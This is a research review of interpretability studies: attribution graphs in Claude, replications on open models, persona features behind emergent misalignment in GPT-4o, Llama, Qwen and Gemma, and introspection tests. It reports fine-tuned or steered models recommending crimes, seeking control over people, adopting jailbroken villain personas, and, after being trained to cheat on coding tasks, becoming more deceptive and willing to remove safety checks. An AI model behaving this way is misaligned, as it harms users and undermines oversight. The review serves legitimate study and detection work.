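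Both accounts use the fact that 6 + 9 ends in 5, but they differ on the tens digit. The graph derives it from an estimate of the whole sum, while Claude's explanation derives it from a carried 1. Claude's explanation is therefore wrong only if the graph leaves out no carrying step. The later section on API tests covers whether Claude's answers alone could settle this.

### What the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are chosen from these successes, and even they cover only a small fraction of what Claude computed. The researchers call them existence proofs, meaning they are evidence that a mechanism operates in certain contexts, but it may not operate in others.

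The traced circuits omit part of the computation because the transcoder is inexact. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%, averaged across layers. The effect of this error varies greatly between prompts. In one test, a user asked for malware in scrambled spelling and Claude refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, which represent computation the transcoder fails to capture, so nobody could trace where the refusal came from.

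The method also freezes attention patterns without explaining them, and in some tasks the interesting part of the computation happens there. When asked when the Second World War ended, Claude correctly chose "(B) 1945". The graph attributed the answer to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but did not show how Claude had recognised 1945 as the right year.

Graphs also leave out inactive features, even though a feature may matter because another has suppressed it. This affects one of the best-known findings about how Claude 3.5 Haiku recognises names. Features that represent being unable to answer a question appear to be active by default, and features for familiar people or things suppress them. Lindsey and colleagues changed these features to make Claude act as though it knew something it did not. They also traced one real hallucination to this mechanism. A researcher's name was familiar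 enough to suppress the "can't answer" features, although Claude could not correctly name one of the researcher's papers.

The team compared prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" to find the suppressed features. An outsider who drew a standard graph for one prompt on an open-weight model could easily miss the mechanism even if the model had it. The open-model case studies below cover other mechanisms, so they aren't evidence for or against this one in open models.

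Finally, the transcoder may compute the right activations in a different way from the original model. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in the corrected replacement model and the original model and compared the effects. The effects were fairly similar one layer later (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over later layers, so a short link in a graph is more trustworthy than a long chain of links.

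Because of these gaps, Lindsey and colleagues thought the method might catch some cases of deception or hidden goals but was very likely to miss important ones. They wrote that, in a formal argument that a model is safe, failing to find problems this way could justify only a very modest change in confidence.

### Repeating the method on open-weight models

Anyone can browse the graphs that Anthropic published for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but drawing a new one requires the model's activations. *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (Anthropic, 29 May 2025) announced a free library for drawing such graphs for open-weight models, and a version on the Neuronpedia website that needs no programming. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, two participants in an Anthropic fellowship, wrote the library with two of the original researchers as mentors. Results from the library are therefore checks on other models,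 made with code by people close to the original team. The research group EleutherAI released a separate implementation.

Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe *circuit-tracer*, a library they tested on models with up to 14 billion parameters. They reproduced two findings from Claude on Google's Gemma 2 2B, a far smaller model. In the Dallas example, the graph again contained Texas features between Dallas and Austin. The model initially gave "Austin" a probability of 44%. When the researchers multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to ten times their original strength, "Sacramento" rose to 30% and "Austin" fell to 9%. In a Spanish prompt about Michael Jordan, they again found separate features for basketball and for Spanish. When they pushed the Spanish features below zero, the model continued in English.

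In most replications, nobody knows the true mechanism, so a plausible graph may still be wrong. The interpretability company Goodfire chose a case where an earlier study had worked out much of the mechanism. GPT-2 Small can complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. In 2023, Hanna and colleagues found neurons in the model that promote years after the starting year and suppress years before it. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes training a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features on the same model and drawing a graph for that sentence.

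Only part of the mechanism recurred. The most influential features did promote larger numbers, but some did so almost regardless of the starting year, and one could promote 62 as the end of a war that began in 1790. Others worked only in a narrow range, and one contributed only when the starting year was 1711. Another influential feature promoted small numbers, the wrong direction for the task, and another promoted even numbers after odd ones. Model size cannot explain these differences, because the 2023 study used the same model. Goodfire had selected features from a single prompt and measured each one's direct effect in isolation, and it suggested that combining many prompts might give clearer results. Transcoders may still tend to break one general rule into many special cases.

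That possibility bears on the addition finding. In August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind published a report on Neuronpedia about circuit tracing across several open-weight models. They observed that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure in a model's activations. Kantamneni and Tegmark had found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by trigonometry, but attribution graphs of the same task show lookup tables for particular combinations of digits. Each graph covers one prompt, so it shows how a model computed one sum and does not directly give the general rule.

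The broad finding about addition still holds up. Ameisen and colleagues report that other studies of language models also found parallel rough and precise calculations that combine into an answer. One of these studies, by Nikankin and colleagues, worked from individual neurons and used no transcoder. Anthropic's 18-layer model showed the same structure less clearly. The parallel paths therefore recur across studies, but the lookup tables may partly reflect how transcoders divide up the computation. Small size doesn't prevent such comparisons, since modest models can add two-digit numbers. The comparisons don't show whether other models also misdescribe how they calculate. Later tests on Qwen, an open-weight family from Alibaba, return to arithmetic and poetry in connection with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

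The joint report found that graphs of small models were usually sensible but incomplete, and that the mechanisms were often less "exciting" than those in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In many cases error nodes blocked the important paths. The results for rhymes partly matched those in Haiku. To find a word that rhymes with "bent", models appeared to combine a feature for "-ent" with features for endings such as "-nt", "-en" and even "-es". The group could not tell whether the models really combine rough clues this way or the transcoder had split one feature into several.

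### Does rhyme planning recur?

Two studies from 2026 tested planning in open-weight models at larger scale and reached partly different conclusions. Both distinguish forward planning, in which an internal representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word, from backward planning, in which the same representation also shapes the words leading up to it. Claude 3.5 Haiku did both in the "rabbit" example.

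Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, studied Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They began with a task that needs planning only one word ahead. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model must choose between "a" and "an", and the choice depends on the word "accountant", which it has not yet written. The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it, while the two smallest always chose "a". Features for "accountant" were active before the article, and switching them off made "an" less likely. When a model had chosen the wrong article, multiplying the planning features by five made "an" more likely. This also worked in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, so they had some of the mechanism for planning but did not use it reliably.

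Couplets gave weaker results. The researchers suppressed features for the original rhyme sound at the end of the first line and strengthened features for a different sound. The two largest models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time; the largest normally rhymes about 60% of the time. To test backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from the original second line and from the line written under steering, and had the steered model complete both. It produced the new rhyme about equally often in each case, so the words written under steering had apparently done little to prepare for it.

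Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) observed in *What's the plan?* that nobody outside Anthropic could reproduce the Claude finding, because the model is proprietary and the method is complex. They used a simpler method that needs no transcoder. For each pair of rhymes, such as "-ing" and "-ight", they took the average activation at the end of lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for the other, and added the difference to the model's activation only at that position. They did this in 23 models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Without steering, for example, Gemma 2 9B followed a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

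| | Lindsey and colleagues | Hanna and Ameisen | Maar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Five Qwen3 models | 23 Gemma, Qwen and Llama models |
| What they changed | Features for whole words | Features for rhyme sounds | Average difference between two rhymes |
| New ending | 70% of cases in 25 poems | About 40% in the two largest models | In most models, about as often as they rhymed unsteered |
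| Earlier words led towards it | Yes, in the examples shown | No clear effect | Yes, in all 23 models |

Much of the disagreement in the last row probably comes from how the two studies measured backward planning. Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the final word of the second, then had the model complete what was left. It produced the intended rhyme more often than chance. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model towards the rhyme during their test, and such a strong cue could hide a slight tendency of the wording to favor that rhyme. Their rule for selecting rhyme features also missed many of them. The choice of models explains less, since both studies included Qwen3.

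In the broader study, steering worked in every model at the last word of the first line, usually in early layers. The activation there has to carry information about the word's sound whether or not the model plans anything, so changing it may be much like changing the word in the prompt. If so, the changed ending of the next line is weak evidence that a plan already exists at that point. The changed wording in the middle of that line is better evidence, because there would be no reason for it to change if the model chose the rhyme only when it reached the last word.

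Forward planning thus also appeared in open-weight models, and backward planning appeared more weakly. Model size could explain much of this weakness, since planning grew stronger with size in both studies. In the larger Qwen3 models, Hanna and Ameisen found a few features that seemed to plan short phrases, such as "in the night", but not whole lines.

Model size does not explain why Claude's plan appears at the newline. Maar and colleagues found a pronounced steering effect at that position only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, although they also studied the larger Qwen3 32B. In Gemma 2 9B, they traced the effect to two attention heads, components that copy information between token positions. The researchers copied the steered activations of just these two heads into an unsteered run. In four example couplets, this recovered between 59% and 93% of steering's effect on the choice between the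 original and the new continuation. Anthropic's graphs take attention patterns as given, so they could not have explained why the heads read from the positions they do.

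## Misaligned persona features in GPT-4o

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that a language model develops after further training on bad examples of one narrow task. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in conversations unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts that they found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and in 6% on a wider set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course, so the code alone does not explain the misalignment.

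In June 2025 OpenAI published *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, in which Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues used GPT-4o's activations to explain emergent misalignment. They proposed that a model learns to imitate many characters, or personas, from the text it is first trained on, and that harmful fine-tuning strengthens some of the bad ones. They reported that one feature, for a toxic character, controlled the misbehaviour more strongly than any other they tested. Researchers can induce emergent misalignment in open-weight models too, so this is one of the easier claims about a closed model to test elsewhere.

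### How OpenAI searched for the features

OpenAI used a form of model diffing, comparing a model's internal activity before and after further training to find what changed. To create misaligned models, the researchers first had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight domains, such as health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers in any domain, but not on correct ones, made it broadly misaligned. After training on bad car advice, for example, the model told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank or start a Ponzi scheme.

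Wang and colleagues then trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model, which predicts text but has not yet learned to act as an assistant. They used only pre-training data, the large body of text a model first learns from, because they expected the important features to form at that stage.

Next they ran the assistant model on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misalignment, before and after harmful fine-tuning. For each feature i they computed

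Δ_i = (mean strength after fine-tuning) − (mean strength before),

averaging over all the tokens except those in the system prompt. They averaged the result over nine misaligned models, eight trained on obviously wrong advice and one on insecure code, and numbered the features by rank. Feature #10 is thus the one with the tenth-largest increase.

A feature can become more active without affecting behaviour, so the researchers steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 features, first at a strength of 0.4 times the size of a typical activation. For the 40 features that caused the most misalignment, they tried strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 and kept the highest one at which no more than 10% of the answers were incoherent. Stronger steering could damage the model so badly that its answers would be of little use for studying the feature. They then selected the ten features that controlled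 misalignment best and interpreted them by looking at the text that activated each one most.

| Feature, strongest first | Rank by increase on the 44 prompts | Rank by increase on the fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona | 10 | 58 |
| Sarcastic advice | 89 | 73 |
| Sarcasm and satire | 31 | 45 |
| Fictional characters' sarcasm | 55 | 47 |
| Common sense turned upside down | 340 | 795 |
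| Fan-fiction conflict | 274 | Below 1,000 |
| Mixed storytelling | 401 | 573 |
| Playing things down | 249 | 322 |
| Harsh reviews | 269 | 316 |
| Writing in the first person | 573 | Below 1,000 |

The last column comes from a second ranking. Wang and colleagues already knew what misbehaviour they were looking for and had prompts that elicited it, an advantage auditors often lack. They therefore repeated the ranking with examples from the fine-tuning datasets in place of the 44 prompts. The four strongest features stayed in the top 100, so an auditor examining that list might have noticed them. The steering stage still relies on a test for the misbehaviour, and the researchers did not know how well it would work without one.

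### Evidence for the toxic persona

In pre-training text, feature #10 was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In one example from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a shorter account of the study, a German fighter pilot boasts about firing on a crowd. In chat data, the feature was most active on offensive passages and on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model ignore its restrictions. Wang and colleagues tested this pattern on a separate collection, where the feature distinguished jailbreaks that give the model a lawless character from other jailbreaks with a score of 0.93 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). This supports the label better than a list of top examples, because the researchers chose the label before running the test.

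Steering the original GPT-4o towards the feature made it answer like a comic-book villain. For example, when a user offered to grant it one wish, it asked for unlimited control over everyone's lives. When the steering was strong enough to cause misalignment, some answers were incoherent or ended abruptly. Steering away from the feature reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. According to OpenAI, it almost eliminated misalignment in the model trained on insecure code but not in the one trained on bad legal advice.

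The feature also did not account for every kind of misbehaviour. Steering towards it led GPT-4o to recommend more illegal acts but not to make more factual errors. Steering towards the "sarcasm and satire" feature did increase factual errors. No single feature reproduced the full pattern of misbehaviour seen in any of the fine-tuned models.

Fine-tuning favours changes that make the training answers more probable. When Wang and colleagues steered the original GPT-4o towards the toxic persona, without any training, it got better at predicting every dataset of wrong advice and worse at predicting almost every dataset of correct advice. Strengthening the feature is therefore an easy way for the model to fit wrong answers, even on subjects such as cars that have no obvious connection with villains. It also brings out the other behaviour associated with the persona.

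OpenAI's o3-mini, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, provided a different kind of evidence. After the researchers trained it by rewarding wrong answers, it sometimes adopted characters such as "AntiGPT" or a "bad boy persona" in its reasoning. It did so on substantially more prompts than a version rewarded for correct answers.

### Detection, early warning and realignment

The change in feature #10 perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the main experiments. This is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be, because Wang and colleagues had selected the feature partly for its rise in nine of those misaligned models. The feature also rose little in models trained on human-written data, though some of them gave misaligned answers. Those models were often incoherent, and their misalignment fell below 1% when the researchers excluded the more incoherent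 versions. The researchers think this misalignment is probably a different phenomenon. If they are right, the feature detects one kind of misalignment, and a low reading would not rule out other kinds.

They also trained GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad data. The feature's activation rose substantially when only 5% of the examples were bad, although the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misalignment appeared in that test when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. Monitoring the feature could therefore reveal bad training data that a behavioural test would miss. The result is weaker evidence that the feature can predict misbehaviour, because the models trained on 5% bad data never showed misalignment on that test.

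A version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on coding tasks is better evidence that the toxic persona feature can give early warning of bad behaviour. This model too scored 0% on the main test while the feature's activation rose, but in further tests it was more deceptive and more willing to remove safety checks.

The insecure-code model was easy to realign. OpenAI reports that 30 training steps on 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment score to 0%. Wang and colleagues give 35 steps for the same result, and elsewhere in their paper the number of examples is 200 or "a few hundred". Training on correct health advice instead left 0.5% misalignment after 35 steps. Anyone able to fine-tune the model could check these scores without seeing its activations, but they would need the activations to check that the toxic persona feature fell after realignment with health advice without returning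 to its original level. This finding means a model can pass the misalignment test while some of the internal change remains.

OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (December 2025) extends the explanation by using the same SAE to examine the 1,000 features whose activation fell most after harmful fine-tuning. The one that fell furthest is most active on the marker that opens each of the assistant's replies. Steering towards it brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in all the misaligned models, a better result than with any other feature, including the toxic persona. Many of the features that best restored alignment caused little misalignment when the researchers steered away from them. Harmful fine-tuning therefore seems to weaken the model's usual helpful character as well as strengthen bad ones.

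### The same search in Llama and Qwen

In May 2025, Andy Arditi and Runjin Chen were already looking for misaligned persona features in open-weight models. They stopped when they learned of OpenAI's study, and later published their early results in *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025). They trained SAEs with 131,072 features each on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They made both models misaligned by fine-tuning them on bad medical advice.

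They measured the change differently from OpenAI. They took the mean activation at the last token before the model's reply, subtracted the mean for the original model, and selected the 200 features whose directions were most similar to the difference. From these they picked ten in each model that seemed relevant to misalignment. One Llama feature was most active on "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks with instructions to be evil, and steering with it made Llama write that it wished for a nuclear meltdown. Other Llama features concerned psychological manipulation, and some Qwen features concerned sarcasm, sadism and fictional villains. Setting the ten features to zero significantly reduced misalignment but did not eliminate it, and the answers stayed coherent.

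The results did not fully match those from GPT-4o. The activation of many of the features also rose when Arditi and Chen trained the models on good medical advice, though usually by less, so a monitor that flagged any increase would give false alarms. SAEs trained only on pre-training text seemed to find fewer relevant features than those trained on chats as well, although the researchers were not confident of this. OpenAI had used only pre-training text, but its SAE had 16 times as many features and was trained on 200 times as many tokens, which may have compensated.

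In reply to a reader's question, the researchers repeated the fine-tuning with three random seeds. In Llama, 145 of the top 200 features were the same in all three runs, including all ten they had picked out. In Qwen, 158 were the same, including five of the ten. So the result is fairly stable across random seeds for fine-tuning. These runs do not show whether it would hold with a newly trained SAE, which Paulo and Belrose found can contain many different features.

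### A larger test on four models

In August 2026, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues at the University of Bonn published a broader replication, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They repeated the diffing on four models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They trained each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security answers and compared it with a copy trained on good answers in the same domain. This comparison removes changes that any training in that domain would cause, which could otherwise confuse the results in the way Arditi and Chen had seen.

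Harmful fine-tuning produced misaligned answers in 16.7% to 35% of cases, depending on the model and the domain. Fine-tuning on good answers produced them in at most 0.4% of cases. In each domain, the researchers took the 200 features that rose most and the 200 that fell most. They read the features' descriptions and chose about 30 per model for steering, with the same 10% limit on incoherence that OpenAI used.

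| Model | Misaligned answers after harmful fine-tuning | Features chosen for steering | Features that caused misalignment | Misaligned answers with the best feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.9–27.1% | 33 | 4 | 24.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.7–26.7% | 25 | 5 | 16.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16.7–27.5% | 39 | 7 | About 35% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25.4–35.0% | 29 | 9 | 62.1% |

The 62% result came from a Gemma 3 feature that is active on attempts to make an assistant "uncensored" or "evil". When steered with this feature, the model called itself a harmful assistant and proposed cruel plans, sometimes adding that they were hypothetical. Vetter and colleagues consider the feature similar to OpenAI's toxic persona. The strongest features in the other models had different themes, such as propagandistic praise in Llama and the view that the end justifies the means in Qwen. An evil character like GPT-4o's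 is therefore one of several routes to misalignment, and the strongest route varies between models.

Steering with almost any feature might have made the models misbehave, so the team also tested 50 random features from the same pool in each of three models. The chosen features produced misaligned answers in an average of 4.6% of cases in Gemma 2, 2.2% in Llama and 3.3% in Qwen, compared with 0.06%, 0.06% and 0.20% for the random features. The chosen features' averages are low because most of them had little effect, but the difference is clear. The team reports no such baseline for Gemma 3, the model with the most striking result.

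How much a feature rose did not predict how strongly it affected behaviour. The Gemma 3 jailbreak feature ranked only between 87th and 120th by increase, and on OpenAI's list the second-strongest feature ranked 89th and the tenth-strongest 573rd. The ranking is useful for narrowing the search, but the evidence that a feature matters comes from steering. Vetter and colleagues could easily have missed strong features, because they considered only the top 200 in each domain and chose among them by description. OpenAI steered with all of its top 1,000, and six of the ten features on its list ranked below 200th.

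Arditi and Chen had already picked out three of the four effective features in Llama and one of the five in Qwen. The two teams selected features by different methods, so the overlap supports the selection. The overlap is not evidence that independent SAEs would find the same features, because Vetter and colleagues used Arditi and Chen's SAEs for both models.

Steering could also undo misalignment. Suppressing a Gemma 2 feature for megalomaniacal declarations reduced misaligned answers to less than 1% in all three domains. Amplifying features whose activation had fallen also worked, as in GPT-4o. Steering a Llama feature for statements about the assistant's role reduced misalignment from 22.9% to 1.7% in the medical model. However, the features that were effective at causing misalignment did not always remove it effectively.

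The team searched a million web pages for the source of the features. The pages that activated them most included stories about villains and domination, which fits OpenAI's view that models learn such characters from pre-training text. But fine-tuning on these human-written pages did not produce coherent misalignment. Fine-tuning on questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote based on the same pages did produce it, and up to 10.4% of Gemma 3's answers were misaligned. OpenAI's models also reacted differently to human-written and synthetic data. The persona explanation does not yet account for this difference, which may come from the question-and-answer format or from something in the way models write.

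### Blocking the features during training

If persona features cause emergent misalignment, preventing them from rising should prevent the misalignment. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, using an SAE from Goodfire instead of Arditi and Chen's. They followed a search much like OpenAI's, with the same 44 prompts, and selected 20 features. They then fine-tuned the original model again with an extra penalty. For a feature that rises with misalignment, the penalty is

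λ · max(0, f_now − f_original)²,

where f is the feature's strength and λ sets the weight of the penalty. It is zero unless the feature becomes stronger than in the original model. Features that fall with misalignment have the reverse penalty.

Without the penalty, training on bad financial advice led to 40% misaligned answers on prompts that the researchers had not used to choose the features. With a strong penalty, only 2.8% of answers were misaligned, but 12% were incoherent. Blocking the same 20 features also reduced misalignment when the researchers trained Llama on bad advice in other domains. Across six domains, a more moderate penalty cut misalignment by an average of 93% and raised incoherence by 2.7 percentage points, while the models still learned to give the bad advice. Blocking random features, or features selected only for how much they had changed, had a smaller effect or none.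 Repeating the procedure on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 7B gave similar results.

Misalignment gradually returned when training continued for several more passes through the data, even with a strong penalty. A new search at the same layer found other features that could steer the model towards misalignment. Ustaomeroglu and Qu conclude that the model had probably become misaligned by a route that bypassed the blocked features. The word "control" in the title of OpenAI's paper therefore needs some qualification, because a few features can be the main cause of misbehaviour in a short training run without being the only way for a model to produce it.

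### Finding the directions without an autoencoder

The results so far all depend on SAEs, but researchers have also found a direction for misalignment without one. Wang and colleagues describe a concurrent study in which Soligo and colleagues averaged an open-weight model's activations over misaligned answers and subtracted the average over aligned ones. Adding the resulting direction made an aligned model misaligned, and removing it made many different misaligned models more aligned. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) later compared representations of general and narrow misalignment. The general one achieved a lower loss and was more robust to disturbance. This agrees with OpenAI's finding that the toxic persona helps GPT-4o predict bad advice, and it suggests why training might produce a broadly bad model when a narrowly bad one would be enough.

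Nadaf looked for personas in Qwen2.5 14B before any harmful training. The model processed the same answer twice, once after a system prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. Because the answer was identical, the difference in activations reflected what the model had been told about the speaker. Nadaf extracted four directions from many such differences in each of four domains. The sets of directions overlapped by 0.51 on average, compared with less than 0.001 for random sets, on a scale where 1 means that they span the same space.

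Removing these directions throughout harmful fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. Adding them to a model with no harmful training made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. However, the removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so it may have prevented more than the spread of misalignment. The blocking experiments on Llama largely avoided this problem. Nadaf also studied only one model, which did not reproduce the effect of the security-course framing. Training on insecure code led to misaligned answers in 1.8% to 5.2% of cases, compared with 4.5% to 8% for the educational version.

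These methods are simpler than an SAE, but researchers have to know beforehand which contrast to look for, such as reckless versus careful. OpenAI's researchers began without the idea of a persona and arrived at it by reading what activated the features. Wang and colleagues say SAEs helped them make progress faster than simpler methods did. This fits Nanda's view that SAEs are most useful for generating hypotheses.

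### How much of the GPT-4o finding outsiders have confirmed

The general claim now has good support. In several open-weight models, harmful fine-tuning strengthens existing directions, many of them associated with jailbroken, manipulative or sarcastic characters. Changing these directions can cause or reduce misalignment. Other SAEs and methods without SAEs give much the same result, so it is unlikely to be an artefact of OpenAI's SAE. The open models have at most 27 billion parameters, but Betley and colleagues found emergent misalignment in the much larger GPT-4o itself, without access to its activations.

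The evidence that these features can give an early warning of misalignment is weaker. The open-weight studies focused on causing and preventing misalignment, and did not test whether a single feature can reveal that 5% of the training data is bad. Arditi and Chen observed that good advice also strengthens the features, which suggests that a reliable warning would need careful calibration for each model.

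Outsiders cannot confirm that feature #10 exists in GPT-4o, that it ranked tenth by increase, or that it steered the model more strongly than the other 999 candidates. OpenAI released its prompts, graders and code for generating the datasets, but even a copy of the SAE would be useless without GPT-4o's activations. Wang and colleagues later published the study at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, but peer reviewers do not normally rerun experiments on a closed model. The similar feature in Gemma 3 makes OpenAI's description more plausible but cannot confirm the ranking, especially since the strongest features in Llama and Qwen had other themes.

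As long as OpenAI keeps GPT-4o's weights, it could check the feature's identity in two ways, even after withdrawing the model from service. It could train a second SAE from a different random seed and see whether the toxic persona feature reappears. With less compute, it could calculate the average difference between the model's activations on aligned and misaligned answers, as Soligo and colleagues did, and report how closely that direction matches feature #10.

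## Reports of introspection in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1

When Claude 3.5 Haiku explained how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying a 1, but its attribution graph contained no such step. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether nine of Anthropic's commercial Claude models could ever report correctly on what was happening inside them. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models tested, did best, and he concluded that they have some introspective awareness but that it is highly unreliable. Reliable introspection would let people ask a model for its real reasons, though it might also help a model hide them.

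### How concept injection works

A language model has read many human descriptions of inner life and can produce a plausible one without drawing on its own internal state. Concept injection gets around this by putting something known into the activations, so that researchers can tell whether the model's report is correct. It is a use of steering. For a word such as "bread", Lindsey recorded the activation just before Claude's reply to "Tell me about bread." and subtracted the average activation for other words:

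v = a(bread) − average of a(other words).

He then added this vector, scaled to a chosen strength, at one layer while Claude processed a different prompt. In this prompt, Lindsey told Claude that researchers could inject "thoughts" into the model and would do so on only some trials. He then asked whether Claude detected one and, if so, what it was about. The injection began just before this question and continued through the reply. Control trials used the same prompt without an injection, so any systematic difference in the answers had to come from the injection.

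Naming the concept is weak evidence of introspection, because steering a model towards bread makes it more likely to mention bread whatever the question. Saying "yes" to detecting something is more informative, but only if the model says it before the concept has affected the text. A model that has already written an out-of-place word can infer from its own output that something is wrong, as any reader could. In one trial, Claude denied detecting anything, described its mental state as "my typical amphitheaters", remarked that this was odd, and changed its answer. Lindsey counted such cases as failures. To succeed, an answer had to be coherent, claim detection before mentioning the concept, and name the concept correctly. Claude Sonnet 4 graded the answers.

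Lindsey sets four conditions for an introspective report. The report must be accurate, it must depend causally on the state it describes, and this dependence must not go through the model's earlier output. The model must also represent the state as its own before reporting it. Lindsey had only indirect evidence that the models met this last condition.

### What Anthropic found

Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was roughly two-thirds of the way through the model. Lindsey chose these settings by comparing results, so 20% is closer to a ceiling for this prompt than to a typical rate. Claude usually missed weaker injections, and stronger ones could overwhelm it. For example, a strong "dust" vector made it report a faint speck of dust. None of the commercial models claimed to detect an injection in 100 control trials, which is compatible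 with a true false-positive rate of up to about 3%, still far below 20%.

Lindsey tested whether injections simply made Claude more likely to say "yes" by injecting the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no. "Yes" answers did not increase. He also tested whether Claude claimed detection as an excuse to talk about the concept, using a prompt that invited it to discuss a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. Claude still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials. Random vectors worked less well, with 9 detections in 100 trials at a much higher strength.

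The results depended heavily on the explanation in the prompt. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injecting a concept raised the rate of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of the 50 answers suggested awareness of the injected concept. Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". Anthropic's later J-lens experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 also examined which concepts a model can report.

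Opus 4 and 4.1 performed best, but among the other models, performance did not closely follow capability. Base models often claimed injections that had not happened, and none detected real injections at a higher rate than it falsely reported them. Some "helpful-only" versions, which Anthropic trains to avoid refusals, also gave many false positives, but helpful-only versions of three older models detected injections significantly more often than they falsely reported them.

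In another experiment, Lindsey forced Claude to reply with a random word and then asked whether it had meant to say that word. Claude normally called it an accident. When he added the word's vector to the activations before the reply, Claude more often accepted the word as intended and invented a reason for it. Adding the vector after the reply had no similar effect, so Claude seems to draw on its earlier activations when judging what it meant to say. The effect was strongest at a layer just over halfway through the model, which was not the layer that worked best for detecting injections. Lindsey takes this difference as a sign of several narrow mechanisms rather than one general ability.

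He acknowledges that he used only one or a few prompt templates per experiment, that injections never occur in ordinary use, and that a vector may carry meanings besides the intended one. The Claude models also differ in too many ways for the comparison to show why Opus 4 and 4.1 did better.

### Partial success in open-weight models

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) ran nearly the same test on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, using Lindsey's 50 concepts and 771 more. At the best layer, 53.9% of Qwen's usable answers and 31.7% of Llama's claimed detection. Neither model gave a false positive, in 30 control trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama. These rates are not comparable with Claude's 20%, because they exclude incoherent answers and do not require the answer to name the right concept. Qwen named the right concept in at most 13.9% of answers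 and Llama in at most 12.9%.

When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. Correct names tended to appear later in the answer than wrong ones. Stopping the injection at the end of the prompt hardly changed detection, but when the injection was at later layers, Qwen mentioned the right concept much less often. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect something unusual without identifying it, and that continued steering then supplies the right word. If Claude works the same way, the correct names in Lindsey's transcripts are weaker evidence of introspection than the claims of detection that precede them.

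Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, studied how Gemma 3 27B detects injections. Lindsey co-wrote the paper, so this is not a fully independent check. Gemma detected about 39% of injections at the usual strength, with no false positives. Using transcoders, the researchers found "gate" features that promote the answer "No", and many earlier features that respond to injections and suppress the gates. Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1% when the researchers reset the gates to the values they have without an injection.

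They also tested public checkpoints of OLMo-3.1-32B. The base model and the version fine-tuned on example answers could not tell injected trials from controls. The ability appeared after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. In Gemma, removing a direction responsible for refusals raised the detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% at a lower injection strength, and the false positive rate from zero to 7.3%. Training a model to refuse, or to deny having thoughts, may therefore hide some of what it can detect.

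Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, injected a concept while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed the first turn of a conversation and removed it before asking about it, so the model could detect the injection only through stored results from the earlier tokens. With a simple question, the probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. When the prompt included a document on how models might access earlier internal states, these probabilities rose to 0.8% and 39.9%. The signal was strong in layers near the end of the model, but the last two or three layers suppressed much of it. The same document lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. A test with a single prompt can therefore easily miss the ability.

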